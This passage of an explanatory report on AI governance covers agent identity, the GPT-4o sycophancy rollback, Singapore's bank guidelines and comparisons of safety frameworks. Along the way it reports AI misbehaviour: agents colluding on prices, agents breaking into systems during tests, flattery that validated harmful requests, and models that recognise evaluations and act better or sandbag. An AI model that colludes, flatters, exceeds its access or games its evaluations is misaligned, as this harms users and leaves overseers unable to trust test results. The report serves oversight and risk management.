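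As an organisation moves down this list, more of the controls it needs depend on other parties. The wholesaler can still cap its own agent's payments, but it can't make a stranger's agent keep logs. Some failures may not be visible to any one company. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents at rival firms that monitor one another's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to collude. Each firm could test its own agent alone and find nothing wrong. Researchers have already studied this behaviour among simpler pricing algorithms.

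Having a single organisation govern all the agents does not guarantee safety either. OpenAI controlled all the agents that attacked Hugging Face but did not understand in time what they were doing.

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by keeping agents apart. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, uses software with built-in agents from many suppliers. By default, it confines each agent to its supplier's product, because the suppliers may not have tested actions across products. This is less convenient, but it gives MSD a system it can understand. Keeping agents apart is less practical for a company whose agents have to trade with outsiders.

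### Agent identity and the work of NIST

When agents from different companies interact, each company needs to know whose agent the other one is and what it is allowed to do. Ordinary login systems are usually designed for one person with fixed permissions, but an agent may act for several people with different permissions or start other agents to do part of its work.

While better systems are being developed, IMDA, like Microsoft, recommends that each agent have its own identity. The identity should be verifiable, recorded in a central register and tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. IMDA also recommends that permissions expire and that the agent be unable to pass them on. As a rule, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

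City Developments, a Singapore property company, had its internal agent tested on this last point. The testers logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and asked about four areas of the business. Over several turns, they moved towards information the account was not allowed to see, such as a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those from an authorised account. A test like this can find leaks that a direct question would miss.

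In the United States, NIST is developing standards that could let such identities work across companies. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the programme launched in February and covers security, identity and how agents work together. According to Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards*, NIST then sought evidence from finance, health care and education, while its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions.

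Two NIST articles followed. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) explained why agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for building one.

On 20 October, NIST also joined the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA in listing ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents in which an agent gets out of control (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices are voluntary, so a supplier whose agent starts sending false invoices may not have followed any of them. The wholesaler therefore also needs its own way to cut the connection.

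## Changing a model already in use: the GPT-4o rollback and the rules for banks

A company can test an agent thoroughly and find a month later that it runs on a different model. Developers retrain, adjust and retire general-purpose models while thousands of products depend on them, and any of these changes can make earlier test results outdated. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made its responses so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. US bank regulators issued guidance on the risks of faulty models in 2011, but the version that replaced it in 2026 leaves out generative AI and agents. Singapore's central bank covers both in guidelines that take effect in stages from October 2027.

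### How a model changes after approval

Lyall warns in *I model updates, why tools change overnight* that organisations that treat generative AI like a stable software library will eventually release errors. A company that installs an ordinary library keeps the copy it tested until it chooses to install another. Most general-purpose models run on the developer's computers, so the developer can change a model without the customer doing anything.

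| Change | Who usually makes it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Further training** | The model's developer | The model's tone or honesty shifts, even if its benchmark scores hold steady. |
| **New instructions or filters** | The developer, or the vendor that built the product | The product refuses requests that it used to handle. |
| **Retirement** | The developer | Customers must move to another model by a fixed date. |
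| **New tools or permissions** | The vendor or the company using the agent | A familiar mistake has larger consequences. |
| **New memories** | The agent, as it works | A false entry affects later tasks. |

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* concludes that an AI system has no "final version" to validate, so an organisation has to keep managing the risk as long as it uses the system.

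### The update that passed its tests

OpenAI had already made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024 (Willison, 2025). For each one, OpenAI trained the model on examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to produce answers with the best combined score across several reward signals.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

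An invented example shows how a small shift can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If feedback counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.0 to 6.6. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.9 to 6.5.

The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. The small share of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. No test before release specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

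The A/B test was poor evidence against the testers' warning. Like the new reward signal, it measured whether people liked the answers, so it was unlikely to detect a fault that people liked.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

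Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the older version first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April. OpenAI could roll back the model because it still had the older version ready to run, but it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

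### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to adjust its training and system prompts and to add guardrails for honesty. The longer account of 2 May dealt with the release process itself. OpenAI said it would:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block it, even if the A/B tests look good;
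- let some users volunteer to try a version before its full release;
- give more weight to spot checks by people who talk to the model;
- add tests for sycophancy;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The new power to block a launch matters most, because more testing would not help if OpenAI again set aside an unwelcome result. But there is no threshold for when a feeling that something is off should block a launch, so the outcome still depends on who decides and how much they want to launch.

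Later decisions suggest that OpenAI now gives more weight to model behaviour. Its safety report for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included measurements of sycophancy, on which GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment results. OpenAI's reviews now cover research and staff use as well as public release.

Replacing a flawed model can also cause problems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained that they had lost a model they relied on. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days.

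### Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, had already examined how major banks managed AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), has a section on monitoring and change management. MAS proposed AI guidelines in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation.

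The most detailed public summaries by lawyers concern the draft. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes a process that starts with finding every use of AI in the institution and listing it in an inventory. The institution then rates how much each use matters, both before and after controls. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* explains the three factors in that rating:

- *impact*, the consequences for the institution and its customers if the AI fails;
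- *complexity*, which depends on the technology, its application and its data;
- *reliance*, which depends on how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people oversee it.

The rating determines how strict the controls should be. These controls include testing, an independent review before deployment, and monitoring afterwards. The draft also calls for robust controls on changes to AI already in use and for a way to retire AI that exceeds the institution's risk tolerance. Because reliance is one of the factors in the rating, an agent's rating should rise when the agent gets more freedom to act.

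The draft guidelines don't have the force of law, but Hogan Lovells expects MAS to assess AI governance during routine inspections. A bank would then have to explain its choices to a supervisor, unlike a company following IMDA's framework for agents. But like the EU's code and California's law, the draft guidelines largely leave it to the organisation making a change to judge whether that change matters.

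Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet the last two sections of the guidelines. These sections contain the controls over AI's life cycle, which covered change management in the draft. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, and a model updated at that pace would have about ten before the deadline.

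MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance companies need on agents. By July 2026, it had begun working with financial companies on safeguards for agents, according to *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026). Firms already use agents to detect fraud, serve customers and do office work. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in June that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" (*Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, The Business Times, 2026).

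### US guidance that leaves out agents

For 15 years, US banks followed SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. It was written for quantitative models, such as formulas that estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have each one validated by people independent of its developers, and validate material changes. The guidance also covered models bought from vendors and called for a contingency plan in case one became unavailable.

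On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new text is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew three related documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. The FDIC said the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

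The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still control these tools under the general rules for managing risk, and adds that the agencies were planning to request information about how banks use AI, including agents.

One reasonable argument for the exclusion is that a bank that rents a general-purpose model usually cannot see how the developer trained it, whereas validators can examine the formula and data behind a credit score. Rapid change is a weaker argument, since a bank most needs a procedure for handling changes when change is rapid. A US bank can still use the steps in the 2011 guidance for its agents, but its supervisors have not said which steps they expect.

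### A bank's agent gets a new model

A hypothetical Singapore bank uses an agent to handle 10,000 disputed card payments a month. The agent reads the customer's message and the payment record and can refund up to S$200 without human approval. The bank rents the agent from a vendor, which announces that it will replace the underlying model. The old version will remain available for 90 days.

The bank starts with its inventory, which lists the exact version of the model, the agent's instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and the employee responsible. The inventory also shows that a tool for summarising complaints runs on the same model, so the bank has to test that tool too.

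Next, the bank reviews the agent's materiality. Impact is moderate because of the refund limit, while complexity and reliance are high. The new version comes with a web browser, which would make the agent riskier. The bank switches the browser off so that it can test the new model without changing anything else.

The bank then runs regression tests, which repeat the same cases on the old and new versions to check that whatever worked before still works. It sets the pass marks before seeing any results.

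| Test | Pass mark | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 past disputes** | At least 97% correct | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| **The 60 false claims among them**, in which customers disputed payments they had made themselves | No more than 5 percentage points worse than the old version | 57 correct (95%) | 48 correct (80%) |
| **300 messages with hidden instructions** | None succeeds | 0 succeed | 0 succeed |

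The new version has a better overall score but fails. It handles honest customers better but accepts too many false claims, a fault that doesn't show in an average over all the cases. If 6% of the monthly disputes are false claims, the bank would wrongly pay 120 of them instead of 30. The new version may also have a rare weakness to hidden instructions, despite its perfect result, because 300 attempts could miss it.

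The vendor adds an instruction to check the customer's earlier purchases before refunding. The bank tests both versions on 60 new false claims, in case the vendor has tailored the instruction to the old ones. The old version gets 57 right again and the new one gets 56, which is a pass. The bank also repeats the other tests, because the added instruction is itself a change.

A reviewer from outside the team must now approve the replacement. *Model Governance*, a practitioner's template, similarly requires a full review for a new model but only a colleague's review and a regression test for a new prompt. The bank's reviewer also reads 50 of the agent's conversations. If anything seems wrong, the bank holds the release until someone has investigated, even if every score is above its pass mark. OpenAI had no such rule when its testers had doubts about GPT-4o.

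For the first month, the bank sends only 5% of disputes, or 500, to the new version. That caps the refunds the new version could wrongly pay at S$100,000, compared with S$2 million if it handled every dispute. But the 500 disputes will include only about 30 false claims, too few to reveal a modest rise in errors. The regression tests can concentrate on rare problems, since the trial is better at finding common ones.

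The bank keeps the old version ready, along with its instructions, settings and a copy of its memory. It practises switching back within 30 minutes, the limit in the template. Switching back does not recover refunds already paid, and the bank must still remove any false notes the new version saved. The old version is no longer available after 90 days, so the bank's contingency plan is to have its staff handle disputes.

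### When the vendor gives no notice

This procedure depends on the vendor announcing the change. MAS's March 2026 handbook, written with 24 financial institutions and other organisations, addresses the possibility that a bank is running an update it never approved. Fintech News Singapore notes that the contract may not cover such updates. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the final guidelines hold institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, so the bank is still responsible for the result.

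One defence is version pinning, which means requesting a fixed version of a model instead of whichever is newest. OpenAI sold developers dated versions of GPT-4o as well as one that followed the changes in ChatGPT. A product pinned to a dated version would not have received the sycophantic update.

A pinned model keeps its old flaws, and it can still behave differently if the developer changes the filters around it. A developer that discovers a new jailbreak may also want to fix it before telling customers, since a warning could help attackers. The best arrangement is probably to pin the model, accept urgent security fixes, and test immediately after each one.

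If the vendor offers no fixed version, the bank can at least look for silent changes. Standard Intelligence recommends sentinel tests, which run the same small set of cases at regular intervals and compare the results. Even if the bank ran them every night, the agent might handle about 330 disputes on an unfamiliar model before anyone noticed. The tests could also miss the change if they contained no false claims.

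Even if the test succeeded, the bank would have no old version to return to. It could take the agent offline, but its staff would then have to process 330 disputes a day.

The bank therefore needs to settle these terms before it signs the contract. In its supplier questionnaire, Risk Ledger asks whether a vendor has a rollback plan and notifies clients of model changes. A large bank may be able to insist on both the plan and the notice, but the building-supplies wholesaler probably could not. If a vendor refuses, the bank can have the agent recommend refunds for an employee to approve, or keep a second vendor's agent tested and ready. If it does neither, it should not let the agent pay refunds.

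## What comparisons of the frameworks have found

Comparisons of the frameworks have found that most leading companies have written thresholds and safeguards but that few let outsiders check them. METR counted which elements twelve company policies contained in December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in July 2026. In November, the World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries and found that only about a fifth have stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed. A committee of the UK Parliament listed the gaps in Britain's rules the same month.

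### Counting what twelve policies contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) looks for nine elements in twelve policies. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven describe protection for model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Nine state when the company would halt deployment, and eight when it would halt development. Seven state that the company intends to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

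The policies also cover different dangers. According to METR's list, eleven include biological or chemical weapons, six include automated AI research, and only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's include manipulation. Under the other ten, a model's skill at manipulating people would not trigger anything on its own.

METR recorded only whether a framework contained an element, not how strong that element was. It credited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with conditions for halting development. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute considered the same version a retreat, because it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival is less careful. Both descriptions are accurate. Two months after METR's count, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the count is out of date for Anthropic.

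### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge quality. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

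| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.01) | C | C+ | D |
| **Meta** | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| **Z.ai** | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- (0.87) | D- | F | F |
| **xAI** | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| **DeepSeek** | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
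| **Mistral** | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The weakest domain was "existential safety", which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies.

Reviewers complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. But quantitative measures are not enough on their own. METR had noted that xAI relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, yet the institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company had no procedure linking a breach to the decision on release.

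The institute also wants thresholds tied to risk. This is closer to ordinary risk management standards such as ISO 31000, under which an organisation sets its criteria for judging risk before it assesses any risks. The Frontier Model Forum would answer that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough for this.

Reviewers found three omissions at nearly every company. None had run a trial with human novices on the flagship model under review. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and developers sometimes paid the outsiders who did test their models. Companies also said little about risks from internal use. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, and it said the tests finished only after staff had used the model widely for a period.

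The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and the institute cannot verify their claims. Mistral came last partly because it has published no framework, but it signed the EU's code, which may require a company to give the AI Office a framework that the public never sees. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing about policy.

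The overall grade also covers more than frameworks. Alibaba Cloud has no published framework but ranks above xAI, which has one. A large part of the difference comes from the domain for current harms, which xAI failed after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. The grade for frameworks is therefore a better measure of a company's framework than its overall rank.

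Developers of agents disclose even less. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 leading agents and found that the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself. Tools and permissions add risks that a safety report on the underlying model does not cover.

### When a model knows it is being tested

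Nearly all these frameworks rely on evaluations, and an evaluation can make a model look safer than it is. Testers may miss some of its abilities. Bengio and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that models also increasingly recognise tests, and a model that does so may perform below its ability or behave better than usual.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the tasks it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 2%. If the next version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.2%. The developer would see a tenfold improvement, although the new version would misbehave as often as the old one in real use.

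A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real use. This may have happened in Anthropic's simulated break-in, where the model knew that nothing was real and so had less reason to hold back.

Evaluators have several ways to respond, each with its own weakness.

- *Draw out more ability.* Better tools and more attempts help, but testers cannot know whether they have found the best method.
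- *Make the test realistic.* Testers can replay real tasks with the original files and messages. Such tests cost more to build, and giving the agent access to real systems would risk more break-ins.
- *Look inside the model.* Researchers can look for internal activity that accompanies the recognition of a test, suppress it and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, the first result was too good. But suppressing that activity may change other things about the model as well.
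- *Rely less on the result.* Safety margins, monitoring and limits outside the model all help, but they cost some usefulness if the model was safe all along.

One of the institute's reviewers objected to relying on inspections of a model's internals because "detection is not prevention". The objection is fair where nobody has decided how to respond to a warning. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's monitors worked, but staff let the run continue. Detection can prevent harm if a warning reliably stops the model, so the rule for responding to warnings needs as much attention as the detection method.

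### Readiness in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares governments instead of companies. The conference is an international organisation based in China, and people from Beijing and Cambridge led the report. It rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The table shows how many countries had "relatively stable" arrangements.

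| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| **Setting and updating standards** | About two-thirds |
| **Watching for signs of risk** | About two-thirds |
| **Independent verification and compliance reviews** | More than 40% |
| **Emergency response and review after an incident** | About 40% |
| **Red teaming (simulated attacks) and safety audits** | Fewer than 40% |
| **Permissions and responsibility for agents** | About one-third |
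| **Reporting of incidents and near misses** | About one-quarter |
| **Risk mitigation, permission limits and deployment control** | About one-fifth |

Governments have made more progress on writing standards and watching for risks than on controlling deployment. About 16 countries (two-thirds) can update their standards, but only about 5 (one-fifth) have a stable way to limit how a dangerous system is deployed.

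Incident reporting is also rare, which makes the other arrangements less useful. Regulators who never hear about near misses have little to base a new standard on, and companies cannot learn from break-ins in other countries. Fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for sharing incident reports across borders.

The report warns against reading its results as a ranking. A published rule counts as evidence of readiness even if enforcement is poor, while an effective but confidential programme may not count. Several AI companies, including Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, contributed to the report. Yi Zeng, who co-led it, was also one of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers, so the two comparisons are not entirely independent.

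### Ten gaps in the UK's rules

Britain is strong in testing AI models but weak in controlling them. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a leading centre for evaluating models, is not a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation. Parliament's cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began an inquiry on 13 October 2026. According to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of four leading developers.

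The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps:

- *Standards and evidence.* The UK has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Officials have no statutory right of access to models, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, and developers need not prove safety before release.
- *Control.* Rules for training, internal use and containment are insufficient. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt deployment, and safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights.
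- *Accountability.* Companies do not have to report incidents. People harmed by AI lack adequate means of redress, and whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

The first gap affects most of the others. An official with the power to stop a model still needs a standard for deciding when to do so, and a company cannot prove that its model is safe enough if nobody has defined "safe enough". Even the EU, whose officials can restrict models, leaves each company to define acceptable risk.

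The committee proposes combining targeted rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, because it does not think any one measure would be enough. Its case for regulation is partly economic, since it expects people and businesses to adopt AI more slowly if they don't trust it.

The committee acknowledges that most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies outside the UK's jurisdiction. The UK could make access a condition of selling a model there, but it could not stop a foreign company from training one.

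On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He quoted a letter in which AISI said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the committee's chair, Byrne, said that Burnham had taken up many of the committee's principles. AISI still could not insist on seeing a model unless laws backed the principle of human control.

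### Why nobody knows whether frameworks reduce harm

These studies compare documents, disclosures, test results and institutions, but none measures whether a framework prevents harm. The four companies with the highest grades in July were the four that later confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June, before those disclosures.

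This does not prove that the grades were wrong. Leading companies run more tests of powerful agents, and they may search their records more thoroughly. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and finds 9, while another has 30 and finds 3. If both report what they find, the second company will look safer even though it had three times as many incidents.

It is harder to tell whether frameworks prevent catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare. If no model helps anyone make a biological weapon next year, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody capable may have tried. Researchers also cannot compare many similar companies with and without frameworks, since only a handful build frontier models.

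Even good evidence that a safeguard works does not show that the framework around it made a difference. A company without a framework might have built the classifiers that would have blocked three of Anthropic's break-ins, simply to protect its reputation. A better study would measure how often a framework made a company delay a release or add a control it would otherwise have skipped, and whether planted attacks succeeded less often afterwards. Outsiders would need internal records for this, and the assessors who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn might be able to get them.

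### Government approval or resilience

Without such evidence, people disagree about where to put the most effort. One side wants governments to set thresholds and decide whether to approve the most dangerous models before release. The committee's call for safety evidence and a stop power is consistent with this approach, and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval compulsory. The main argument for it is that some harms are irreversible, because a government cannot recall a pathogen or a downloaded model. Competition also discourages companies from waiting.

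The other side puts more weight on institutions and on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They want many defences, of which aligning models is only one, and consider resilience the most neglected. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

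Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, refusing approval to one company delays a dangerous ability only until another developer releases it. Resilience would also help against a model that passed its tests by mistake. A hospital that can work without its computers is safer whether an attacker uses an approved model, a stolen one or none at all.

Supporters of approval can reply that even a short delay is useful if defenders use it to repair software or prepare hospitals. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to making the status quo a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars despite evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

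A more serious objection is that obstacles may slow AI's benefits more than its harms. A new drug has to go through clinical trials, while a criminal can launch a new cyberattack without anyone's permission. Defenders may also be slower than attackers, because a bank has to test a software fix before installing it. Supporters of resilience can answer that many attackers face obstacles too, such as the laboratory skill needed to make a weapon, and that defenders' slowness is a reason to reform institutions now.

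The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* report suggests matching controls to the type of harm. For harms that are frequent and spread quickly, it puts prompt response and containment first. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests and thresholds before deployment, along with ways to roll back or shut down the system. Under that division, approval before deployment would suit a model that might help make a new pathogen, while fraudulent invoices would be handled mainly with payment limits and a quick way to stop the agent. Cyberattacks are harder to place because most are reversible, but an attack on a power grid may not be.

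The two sides also differ over how much time institutions have to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that institutions have less time, although AI can greatly speed up research without doing all of it alone. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, institutions will probably have less time than they hoped.
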